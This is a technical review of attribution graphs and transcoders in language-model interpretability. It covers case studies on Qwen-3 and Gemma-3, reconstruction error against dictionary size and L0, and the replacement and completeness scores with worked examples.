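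For couplets, the researchers computed up to 100 graphs per model. In the larger models, the graphs contain features for the sound at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features cause attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve that sound, which leads to a rhyming word. When steered towards a new sound, the larger models rhymed with it about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

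The words before the rhyme did not adapt to the new rhyme, however. A steered model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether the line had been written for the old rhyme or the new one. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had features for a specific word such as "night" slightly before the word itself, often before a set phrase such as "in the night".

This is much weaker planning than in Haiku. Qwen-3 may plan less, which fits the improvement with model size on the simpler tasks, or its transcoders may lack features for planned words. Hanna and Ameisen had the same problem on the "is" and "are" task, where features for the numbers 1 to 3 were more common than features for larger numbers. They could not tell whether the models represent small numbers differently or the transcoders missed the larger ones.

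### Circuits that start from an image

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, an open Google model that accepts images and text. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each image into 256 tokens, which the language model processes together with the text. The team trained per-layer transcoders on text and on images paired with captions or questions.

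Researchers showed a model a picture of Mars with the words *This is the planet*. In the attribution graph, features for the appearance of planets led to more specific features and then to one that combines the look of Mars with the word *Mars*. Features for rockets and space shuttles were also active, although the picture contained neither. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from the graph for a picture of Earth, the later features and the output changed to match Earth.

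The researchers traced other cases only in part. For a picture of a sum such as 1+2, the graph contained features for small numerals, groups of three objects and mathematical operations. The researchers think the operation features perform the addition, but they did not trace how. They also found it hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

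When given a picture of a hand with six fingers, the model answered that there were five. The graph showed a direct path from the image to the answer through a visual feature for hands and the number five, with no sign of counting. The score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits, and the team found no feature for six objects. The graph plausibly explains why the model answered five, but not why it missed the sixth finger. The vision encoder may not have passed on information about the extra finger, or the language model may not have used it.

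Yang and colleagues claim to have proved that their circuits are causal, but their evidence is weaker than Anthropic's. They ran the interventions on the replacement model, so the results are less informative about Gemma itself. They also judged the changes by eye, studied only one model, and grouped the features by hand. They acknowledge that the manual work made quantitative evaluation difficult.

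### Newer Claude models

Published evidence on newer Claude models is thinner. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods Anthropic experimented with during its alignment assessment. Anthropic evidently still considered the graphs worth trying on its strongest models almost a year after the Haiku study, but the list doesn't show how many behaviours they explained.

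A follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes how to add attention to the graphs. Some of its case studies confirmed hypotheses from the Haiku study that the researchers could not validate at the time.

### What the successful cases have in common

Most of the successful prompts are short, and a single token decides the answer, both of which make a graph easier to read. For a picture of a sea otter, Yang and colleagues had to draw two graphs because the model writes the animal's name as two tokens. The 256 image tokens also added to the computation. Computing what activates the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

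A short prompt and a single deciding token are not enough for a behaviour to trace cleanly. The Spanish prompts did not trace, although they are about as short as the English ones and the choice between "el" and "la" is also a single token. A single deciding token may not be necessary either. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting a graph from a direction in the model's internal state that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, but they note that little work has tried this.

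The successful cases also tend to involve common concepts, such as Texas, "small", "rabbit" and the last digit of a number. A transcoder has a limited number of features, so it is more likely to have learned one for a common concept. The model is also more likely to handle common concepts well. Limits in either the transcoder or the model could explain the missing features for Spanish nouns, larger numbers and six objects. To find out which, researchers would need to vary the transcoder while keeping the model fixed.

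Researchers often trace only prompts that the model gets right, which makes the two causes even harder to separate. For example, Hanna and Ameisen computed couplet graphs only for completed rhymes. They did include failures on the "an" prompts, and there the 4B and 8B models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. So a graph with little in it may accurately reflect a model that isn't doing much.

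The clean cases differ from the rest mainly because their interesting step doesn't depend on which tokens the model attends to. Addition fits well, since the difficult part happens at the equals sign, after attention has brought in the numbers. In the acronym, the graph accounts for the letters that attention heads copy but leaves out what "National" does. The link from "opposite" to "large" is missing for the same reason. For the Qwen-3 couplets, Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to show that features for the end of a line guide attention. When they suppressed these features on the first line, every model above 0.6B rhymed less than 20% of the couplets it had previously rhymed correctly.

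Still, the pattern is partly due to how the cases were chosen. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention was not the crux, and that they had found many others where it was, which made the graphs "essentially useless."

### The parts that nobody draws

Even in the clean cases, the published diagram shows only a small part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave out the "boring" circuits, and they chose not to measure how much of the answer the remaining diagram accounts for. They suggest, as one remedy, comparing many prompts of the same type and ignoring the features that appear in all of them.

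The "a" and "an" task gives some idea of how much is missing. Hanna and Ameisen found that only a small share of the influence between the prompt and the output passed through planning features, even when the model answered correctly. They think much of the rest passes through features that recognise the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. These features explain why the model produces an article at all, but the researchers wanted to understand why it produces the right one, which the planning features explain.

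The diagrams omit some interesting features. In both the Austin and the "rabbit" graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found late features that are active just before the expected word and make it less likely. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know exactly what the features do or why they are so common in the last layers.

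## Reconstruction error by dictionary size, model and prompt

When a graph has no feature for a Spanish noun or a group of six objects, either the model doesn't represent the concept or the transcoder never learned it. Reconstruction error measures how much the transcoder misses overall. In published tests on language models, it ranges from about a tenth to almost a third of the MLP outputs, depending on the model and on how researchers trained the transcoder. Much less is known about the error on particular kinds of prompt, even though each graph describes a single prompt.

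### Error and the number of active features

MLP outputs are much larger in some layers and models than in others, so researchers express the error as a fraction. A common version is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over many tokens, $y$ is the true output of an MLP layer, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction, and $\bar{y}$ is the layer's average output. The FVU is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that outputs $\bar{y}$ for every token. Some researchers instead report the explained variance, which is one minus the FVU, so an explained variance of 0.8 means an error of 20%.

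FVU can make the error look small because it squares the distances. At an FVU of 11.5%, the reconstruction's typical distance from the true output is about 34% (the square root of 0.115) of the true output's typical distance from the average.

The error depends heavily on L0, the average number of features active per token. More active features allow a closer reconstruction, but each one becomes a node, so the graph gets harder to read. Training balances the two by minimising

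$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the error, and the second is the penalty on active features. In the penalty, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the size of its decoder weights, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one. Researchers choose $\lambda$, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a larger error.

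Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because preliminary work suggested that graphs were interpretable at that level. Their error figures partly reflect this choice, since they could probably have reached a lower error by accepting more crowded graphs.

An error figure without an L0 can be misleading. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on two image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, with the same $\lambda$. In the part of each network that processes the image, the error was 4% to 23% for FLUX and 1.3% to 6.2% for SD3.5. But the FLUX transcoders had 137 to 584 active features per token, while the SD3.5 transcoders had 867 to 2,986. Feature activations in SD3.5 are about ten times smaller, so the same $\lambda$ penalised them less. The lower error for SD3.5 is therefore not evidence that its transcoders would be better at the same L0.

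### Larger dictionaries

Dictionary size is the total number of features in a transcoder. When Ameisen and colleagues increased it from 300,000 to 10 million for 18L, the reconstruction error fell while L0, the number of features active per token, stayed roughly the same. When they increased it from 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku, both the error and L0 fell. The largest dictionary for 18L had an error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88, and the largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

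A larger dictionary lowers the error because it has more features to choose from, so the few active on each token can fit it more closely. In the largest dictionaries, fewer than one in 100,000 features is active on any token.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of dictionary size. Larger dictionaries also received more training, so some of the improvement may come from that. The number of training steps grew slightly more slowly than the number of features, and the largest run used about 3 billion tokens for 18L and about 16 billion for Haiku. For Haiku, the researchers also raised the penalty on active features as the dictionary grew, because L0 would otherwise have increased. They kept the penalty constant for 18L.

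Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated ratings of feature interpretability. Both did much better than the model's own neurons, even when the researchers ignored weakly active neurons to make the rest easier to interpret.

Even the largest dictionaries leave a considerable error. Ameisen and colleagues say this is partly because the dictionaries are still too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. They call the missing part the model's "dark matter".

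### Why the error differs between models

It would be a mistake to conclude from 11.5% and 21.7% that the method works half as well on Haiku as on 18L. The two figures differ in several respects besides the model:

- The Haiku transcoder had more active features per token. This should lower its error, so at the same L0 the gap might be even wider. However, L0 counts features in all layers together. In 18L, 88 active features across 17 MLP layers is only about five per layer. The equivalent number for Haiku depends on how many layers it has.
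- The Haiku dictionary was three times as large, but Haiku is also a more capable model. Ameisen and colleagues found that its features often represent richer abstractions than those in 18L. A dictionary of 30 million features may cover less of what Haiku represents than 10 million features cover in 18L.
- 18L was trained only to predict text, so its transcoder saw only that kind of text. The Haiku transcoder also saw data from the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.
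- Each figure is a fraction of the model's own MLP outputs. One percent of Haiku's activity and one percent of 18L's need not be equally important to the answer.

Anthropic's best transcoder for Haiku missed a larger share of the MLP activity than its best transcoder for 18L. Most of the quantitative tests are on 18L, while the best-known case studies are on Haiku, so the test results may make the Haiku graphs look more complete than they are.

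Cross-layer dictionaries for open models are usually much smaller. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They report an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8, or an error of 20% to 30%. Their Llama transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about a million. They trained it on 300 million tokens of web text in 17 hours, using eight high-end graphics processors.

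The 12.5% "reconstruction error" that Draye and colleagues also report is the distortion from compressing the model's recorded activations before training, not the transcoder's error. The compression reduced storage for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for small models of their own and for Llama-3.2-1B. They stopped training once the explained variance was above 70% and L0 was below 10, so they did not look for the lowest possible error. The two papers share several researchers, so they are not independent evidence about what open tools can achieve.

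| Model | Features in total | L0 | Error | Training tokens for the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L (Ameisen and colleagues) | 10 million | 88 | About 11.5% | About 3 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | About 16 billion |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | About 1 million | Below 100 | About 20–30% | 300 million |
| 12-layer multilingual models (Harrasse and colleagues) | About 295,000 | Below 10, possibly per layer | Below 30% | About 200 million |

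If the limit of 10 in the last row applies to each layer, the total L0 across 12 layers could be as high as 120, which is more than in 18L. If it applies to the whole model, the last row would be far sparser than any of the others, and the same error would be much more impressive.

Researchers can now trace many other open models. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, with transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page, only the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have cross-layer transcoders. For two small Qwen-3 models, BluelightAI released cross-layer transcoders with about 573,000 features, trained on roughly 750 million tokens. PyPI's page for *circuit-tracer*, the open software for drawing graphs, lists cross-layer dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b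 with up to 2.5 million features. The cross-layer dictionaries for Qwen-3 and Gemma-2-2b are at most a twelfth of the size of the largest one for Haiku, although the models are probably smaller too.

Draye and colleagues describe low reconstruction error as a stand-in for the replacement score, the share of a graph's influence that runs from the input tokens through features. When they trained directly for a better replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy.

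### Replacing every MLP layer at once

The error figures so far come from testing each layer separately, with the correct input from the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls this kind of test reconstruction and distinguishes it from replacement, which tests how well the replacement model approximates the original as a whole. Replacement is harder because the transcoder's errors in earlier layers affect its input in later ones.

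The researchers found that, at a similar L0, replacing MLP layers with transcoders changed the predictions of Gemma 3 models more than those of comparable Llama and Qwen models. They link this to the extra normalisation step Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer. A model's design can thus affect how well transcoders work on it, even when size and capability are similar.

The 50% match between 18L and its replacement model comes from this harder kind of test. The match rate improved with dictionary size, and cross-layer transcoders again did better than per-layer ones.

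The 50% figure comes from a filtered sample of ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly and with a probability below 80%. For example, one prompt is a passage about a grant for students to work in a lab "over the", and the correct next word is "summer". Very predictable tokens, such as the second half of a common word, would have made the test too easy. Including them would probably raise the match rate.

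The filter also removes every token that 18L got wrong, and the effect is harder to predict. A model that makes a mistake is often unsure between several tokens, and a small reconstruction error could easily change which one it ranks first. So the match rate might be lower on the model's mistakes, which are often the outputs that people most want to explain.

A short formula describes how errors compound from layer to layer. Let $\delta^{\ell}$ be the difference between the residual stream of the replacement model and that of the original at layer $\ell$. Leaving attention aside, the difference at the next layer is

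$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \delta^{\ell} + \left(\tilde{y}^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\right) - e^{\ell}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction for the correct input, $e^{\ell}$ is its error on that input, and $\tilde{y}^{\ell}$ is its reconstruction for the input it actually receives in the replacement model. Even if the transcoder made no new errors at a layer, the difference $\delta^{\ell}$ from earlier layers would remain in the stream and would also change the transcoder's output.

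That change, $\tilde{y}^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, can be large for two reasons. Ameisen and colleagues trained the transcoder only on activations from the original model, so it never learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. A tiny change in the input can also push a feature's pre-activation below the JumpReLU threshold, which sets its activation to zero. The replacement model also recomputes attention, so errors in the residual stream can make a head attend to the wrong tokens, and attention can carry errors from one token to another.

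Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 17 MLP layers in 18L had a 4% chance, independent of the others, of introducing an error that changes the final token. The chance of reaching the end without such an error would be $0.96^{17}$, or about 50%. Real errors are not independent across layers, and some may cancel out, but a 50% match rate is compatible with a transcoder that rarely makes a decisive error at any single layer.

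The 50% match measures how often the features produce the answer without error correction. In the other half of the sampled cases, they would have led to a different token. This isn't the success rate of the graphs, because the local replacement model corrects the errors at every layer.

### Garbled text, rare names, languages and chat

An average error can hide prompts on which the transcoder misses almost everything. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a garbled request to write malicious software, in which the words had random capitals and extra letters. Almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of Haiku's reply, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

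Haiku might have decoded the request and recognised that it was harmful, or it might have reacted to the garbling itself, which people often use to get around safety training. If it reacted to the garbling, it might also refuse a harmless request written the same way. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what Haiku computed on the garbled tokens, which the graph leaves out.

Ameisen and colleagues think the failure is unsurprising because the prompt is very different from typical text. A transcoder learns to imitate MLP layers on its training text, and many functions can agree on that text but differ elsewhere. So a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have a large error on unusual prompts. But this is a single example, and the researchers do not say how many other garbled prompts they tried or how large the error was.

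Rare names should cause a milder version of the same problem, because a transcoder is usually trained on much less text than the model it imitates. For example, Harrasse and colleagues trained their 12-layer models on 3.55 billion tokens and the transcoders on about 200 million. A name that occurs once in every 100 million tokens would appear about 35 times in the model's training text and about twice in the transcoder's, giving the model some chance to learn the name and the transcoder almost none. The name would then show up in a graph as error nodes, or as broader features such as "surname" or "athlete". Training the transcoder on more text would help, since the name would appear about 160 times in the 16 billion tokens that Anthropic used for Haiku.

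However, this is an argument about what to expect, not a measurement. It also assumes that a feature needs many examples of its own concept, but a transcoder might represent a rare name quite well by combining common features.

The effect of language is better studied, though not by measuring error rates. Harrasse and colleagues trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained the transcoders on equal amounts of activity from all five languages. Transcoders trained mostly on English activity would have learned more English features, and the other languages would have looked less developed in the graphs than they are in the model.

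The equal mix helps show whether a feature is missing because of the model or because of the transcoder. The researchers asked the models for the opposite of "men" in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, the graphs for most other languages had a group of features for the concept of men and women, but the Arabic graph did not. The group appeared in the Arabic graph for models trained on 50% English or less. When the researchers activated these features in the 90% English model, it gave the correct Arabic answer.

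The transcoder had therefore learned the relevant features and had seen as much Arabic as English, so the model probably caused most of the failure by not activating them. The researchers tried a range of intervention strengths, up to a factor of 30, to find one that worked, which weakens the evidence from the intervention. It shows that the features can produce the right answer, but a strong enough push towards "women" might succeed even if something else had caused the original failure.

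Even with equal training data, Arabic would still be difficult because the software that splits text into tokens breaks many Arabic words into small pieces. By the researchers' measure, 89% of Arabic tokens are fragments without a meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. The model's first layers, up to about layer 3, therefore have to reassemble words before processing their meaning, and a transcoder has to reproduce this extra work. Garbled English probably creates a similar problem, because random capitals and extra letters also break words into unusual pieces.

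For chat, the main concern is the transcoder's training data. Refusals and other typical assistant replies are rare on ordinary web pages. A transcoder trained only on web text would have little opportunity to learn features for them, so a graph of a refusal might contain few readable features where they matter most. Anthropic's use of assistant training data for the Haiku transcoder reduces this risk. Google DeepMind took a similar approach with sparse autoencoders, a related tool that learns features by reconstructing a model's activations. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team adapted every autoencoder trained on a base Gemma 3 model to the corresponding chat model.

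Open transcoders are sometimes applied to text or model versions that differ from those they were trained on. Neuronpedia's *10-TRANSCODER-HP* page lists the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, as the training data for a transcoder of Qwen3-4B, which is a chat model. One of the demonstrations on PyPI applies transcoders from the base version of Gemma-2-2b to the chat version. This can work if chat training changes the MLP layers only a little, but anyone using such a transcoder to study refusals should first check how much of the graph consists of error nodes.

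Ameisen and colleagues, Draye and colleagues, and Harrasse and colleagues have not published error rates for rare names, for individual languages, or for chat compared with web text. The belief that the error is higher on such prompts rests on reasoning and on isolated examples like the garbled request. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by running an existing transcoder on a few thousand prompts of each type and calculating the FVU for each, without drawing or judging any graphs. The results would help users decide which prompts are worth tracing.

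### What larger dictionaries cost

If some concepts have no feature because the dictionary is too small, training a larger one may help, but computing power limits its size, especially for cross-layer transcoders. In a 12-layer model, a feature in the first layer needs separate decoder weights for all 12 layers, a feature in the second needs them for 11, and so on, so one feature in each layer requires 78 sets of decoder weights in total. The transcoders that Harrasse and colleagues trained for their 12-layer models have about 1.5 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as the models.

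Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one high-end GPU, and training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. The second dictionary is only two and a half times as large, but training would take about 18 times as long because the model is bigger and the transcoder needs more training text.

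Larger dictionaries also have narrower features, a drawback that more computing power doesn't remove. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to be less general.

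The penalty on active features helps to explain this. For example, a transcoder that has to represent 100 possible next words in 20 kinds of context could use one feature for each word and one for each context. It would then need 120 features, with two active at a time. With one feature for each combination, it would need 2,000 features, but only one would be active at a time. The penalty depends on the number of active features, not on the size of the dictionary, so training tends to favour the combinations once the dictionary has room for them.

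Researchers call this feature splitting. It can lead to feature absorption, in which specific features take over some of a general feature's cases and the general feature no longer activates on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The label "US cities" would fit most of that feature's activity but would wrongly include the two cities that people mention most.

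Feature splitting makes graphs harder to compare. Two prompts may rely on the same mechanism but share few features, because each activates different narrow features. To recognise the mechanism, a researcher has to group these features into supernodes by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. The twelve "during" prompts are an easy case because the features all promote the same word. Features in the middle of the model are harder to group, since no single word identifies what they share.

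Narrow features also need more precise labels. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between their labels and what features represent another major source of error, separate from what the transcoder misses. They made mistakes with the addition features, and they expect that telling apart dozens of slightly different refusal features would be much harder.

However, larger dictionaries did better on two automated measures of interpretability. The two findings are compatible. A narrow feature can be easy to describe on its own because it is active in only one kind of context, but describing a whole mechanism takes more of these features.

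A smaller dictionary would have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues found signs that larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions, so the best size may depend on whether a researcher wants to find a mechanism or test one. They expect that a real solution will need dictionaries with several levels, in which a general feature for saying "during" exists alongside its narrower versions. Other researchers have proposed sparse autoencoders of this kind, called Matryoshka autoencoders.

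## How much of a graph runs through readable features

Reconstruction error includes misses that make no difference to the answer, so for a single graph it is more useful to measure how much of what produced the token came through features a person can inspect and how much came from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues do this with two scores, replacement and completeness, which both rely on an estimate of how strongly each node influences the output.

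### Adding up influence along every path

The weight of an arrow measures only the direct effect of one node on another. A feature in an early layer may have no arrow to the output and still affect it strongly by activating features that activate others. An estimate of the feature's influence therefore has to include every path from it to the output.

The calculation first replaces each arrow's weight with its absolute value, so that inhibition and excitation count alike. It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights entering the same target node, which gives the arrow's share of that target's input. Let $A$ be the table of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

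The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-arrow paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ gives the same for three-arrow paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because arrows never loop back, and the expression on the right gives the result in one step. The row of $B$ that belongs to an output token contains the influence of every node on that token. If the graph has several output tokens, the researchers average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

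Influence can also be described using a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk follows one of the incoming arrows, chosen with a probability equal to that arrow's share. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. Every walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, because neither has incoming arrows.

### The two scores on a small graph

Suppose that a graph contains one token, one feature and one output. The feature receives 3 from the token and 1 from an error node. The output receives 4 from the feature, 1 directly from the token and 1 from a second error node. After normalising, the feature gets 3/4 of its input from the token and 1/4 from the error node. The output gets 4/6 from the feature and 1/6 from each of the other two. Four paths lead to the output:

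| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token → feature → output | 3/4 × 4/6 = 1/2 |
| Token → output | 1/6 |
| Error node → feature → output | 1/4 × 4/6 = 1/6 |
| Error node → output | 1/6 |

The replacement score is the share of this total that starts at a prompt token. Here it is 1/2 + 1/6, or about 0.67. The remaining third starts at error nodes.

The completeness score covers only the immediate inputs of each node. It is the share of those inputs that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the example, 5/6 of the output's input and 3/4 of the feature's input come from somewhere other than an error node. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 2/3, so the score is

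$$\frac{1 \times \frac{5}{6} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4}}{1 + \frac{2}{3}} = 0.80$$

Completeness is higher because it counts all 4 units that the output receives from the feature as explained, even though a quarter of the feature's own input came from an error node. The replacement score excludes that quarter because it traces influence back to its origin. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit".

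The two scores are closely related. Let $R$ be the replacement score, $C$ the completeness score, and $L$ the average number of arrows in a backward walk. Then

$$1 - R = (1 - C)\, L$$

In the example, $L$ is 5/3, and 0.20 × 5/3 gives the missing third. So if two graphs lose the same share of input to error nodes at every step, the one with longer paths has the lower replacement score. With a loss of 20% per step, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 41% after four.

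### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

This relation helps explain what Ameisen and colleagues found when they compared the two kinds of transcoder, each with 10 million features, on 18L.

| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |

These figures are best treated as illustrations. The scores appear next to two graphs of a single prompt, *Examiner interviews are available via*, which 18L continues with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "representative" but do not say whether the scores belong to that prompt or are averages. They did calculate averages over 260 short passages of ordinary text, but published them as a chart without the values. The path lengths appear next to graphs of a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities.

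The two transcoders have almost the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores. If the scores in each row belong to the same graph, the formula gives an average backward walk of about 2 arrows for the cross-layer graph and 2.9 for the per-layer graph. This measure differs slightly from the path lengths in the table, which leave out paths that start at error nodes. The per-layer transcoder seems to lose only slightly more at each step, but its graph has more steps.

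Many of the additional steps come from features that pass the same information along, as in the chain of Copenhagen features described earlier. One reason models need such chains is that the numbers in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. Normalisation shrinks older information relative to newer information, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in 18L, and other researchers had seen it in several open models. A single cross-layer feature can do all of the amplification. In a per-layer graph, one missing feature breaks the chain, and the reader can't follow the path any further back.

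The comparison uses an equal number of features, which favours the cross-layer transcoder because its extra decoder weights take more compute to train. At equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

Larger dictionaries also improved the scores considerably, with diminishing returns, but no increase in size helped as much as switching to cross-layer features. Even for the largest cross-layer dictionary, a replacement score of 0.61 would mean that 39% of the influence on the output starts at nodes nobody can interpret.

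### Why scores from different dictionaries are hard to compare

A transcoder can get a better score just by having more active features. If the model's own neurons were used in place of features, they would reproduce every MLP output exactly, so there would be no error nodes and both scores would be 1. But the graph would consist of thousands of mostly polysemantic neurons and would explain very little.

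For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues plotted the scores against L0. A higher score is a clear improvement only if L0 is the same or lower. They also drew graphs using only the more active neurons, choosing the cut-off so that automated ratings of these neurons' interpretability roughly matched those of the features in their smallest dictionaries. They counted the discarded activity as error, which makes the comparison with transcoders reasonably fair.

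Other groups often publish scores without this information. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One of their example graphs, for a GPT-2 prompt asking for the opposite of "large", has a replacement score of 0.77. Anthropic's replacement and completeness scores were much lower, at 0.61 and 0.80, although its dictionary was about ten times the size of the one for Llama. The higher scores could be due to smaller models, easier prompts or more active features. Draye and colleagues do not give the exact L0 alongside the scores, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

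The two groups may also calculate completeness slightly differently. A replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 imply an average backward walk of about four arrows, which is surprisingly long for a cross-layer transcoder. The scores are rounded, so the true figure could be closer to three. Alternatively, one group's calculation may include nodes that have no inputs. Tokens and error nodes receive nothing from error nodes, so counting them as complete would raise the score. In the small graph above, the score would rise from 0.80 to 0.875.

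### What counts as explained

Both scores depend only on whether influence comes through an error node, so influence through any feature counts as explained, even if the feature has no label. A polysemantic feature counts as much as one with a single clear meaning, and correcting a wrong label, such as the first one for the 6-plus-9 feature, does not change the scores.

Influence that an attention head carries between tokens also counts in full toward the replacement score, so a graph can score close to 1 without showing why the model attended to the right token.

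The scores also describe only the local replacement model, so they can't show whether the original model uses the same mechanisms. Influence does have some predictive value for the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

The arithmetic can also mislead. Suppose that in the small graph the error node lowered the feature's input by 1 instead of raising it. With absolute values, the replacement score would still be 0.67. Setting negative weights to zero, an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, would give 0.83. Neither version is wrong, but the share of influence in a graph is not the same as the share of a feature's net activation.

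Activation thresholds cause a similar problem, because they can let a small amount of unexplained influence decide an answer. If the threshold of the feature in the small graph were 3.5, the 3 units from the token would not activate it without the 1 unit from the error node. Removing the error node would switch the feature off, and the output would lose 4 of the 6 units it receives. But the influence calculation attributes only a sixth of the output to the path from the error node through the feature.

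Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to identify prompts on which the method does badly, rather than as quantities to maximise. The scores suit the second purpose well because a low replacement score reliably indicates that a large part of the graph can't be traced, though a high score means only that the graph contains something to read.

### What pruning removes

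Researchers lose some of the explained influence when they prune a graph to a readable size. The standard procedure ranks all nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then ranks the arrows between the remaining nodes by each arrow's share times the influence of its target, and keeps the top ones that account for about 98%. The number of arrows falls about 500-fold, far more than the number of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

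Counting the removed nodes as error nodes and recalculating the scores measures how much a pruned graph still explains. The published results are for one prompt, *The International Advanced Security Group (IA*, which 18L completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

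The most influential nodes add the most to the completeness score. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises it by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04, despite adding more than three times as many nodes. Someone who only wants the main idea loses little by ignoring the last hundred nodes. But at the default setting, which keeps just 55 nodes, almost a third of the weighted input is missing from the graph.

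After pruning, the score no longer separates what the transcoder missed from what the researchers chose to discard. The distinction matters because a reader can recover discarded features by raising the threshold, but not the contents of an error node. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save computing time by tracing back only from the nodes that look most influential. Unexplored nodes also count as errors, so the score then depends partly on how long they run the calculation.

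### After grouping features into named steps

Ameisen and colleagues did not score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, but Birardi and Paulo scored a similar diagram of the Dallas prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026). They used Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer dictionary with about 2.5 million features.

Their method groups features automatically. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as *The capital city of Texas is Austin*. The researchers measure how each feature responds to these prompts, and fixed rules then assign it a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For example, one feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could suggest that it detects that word. On the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as",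 always just before "capital", so the rules classified it as a feature that promotes saying "capital".

| Version of the Dallas graph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped automatically | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Grouped by a person | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

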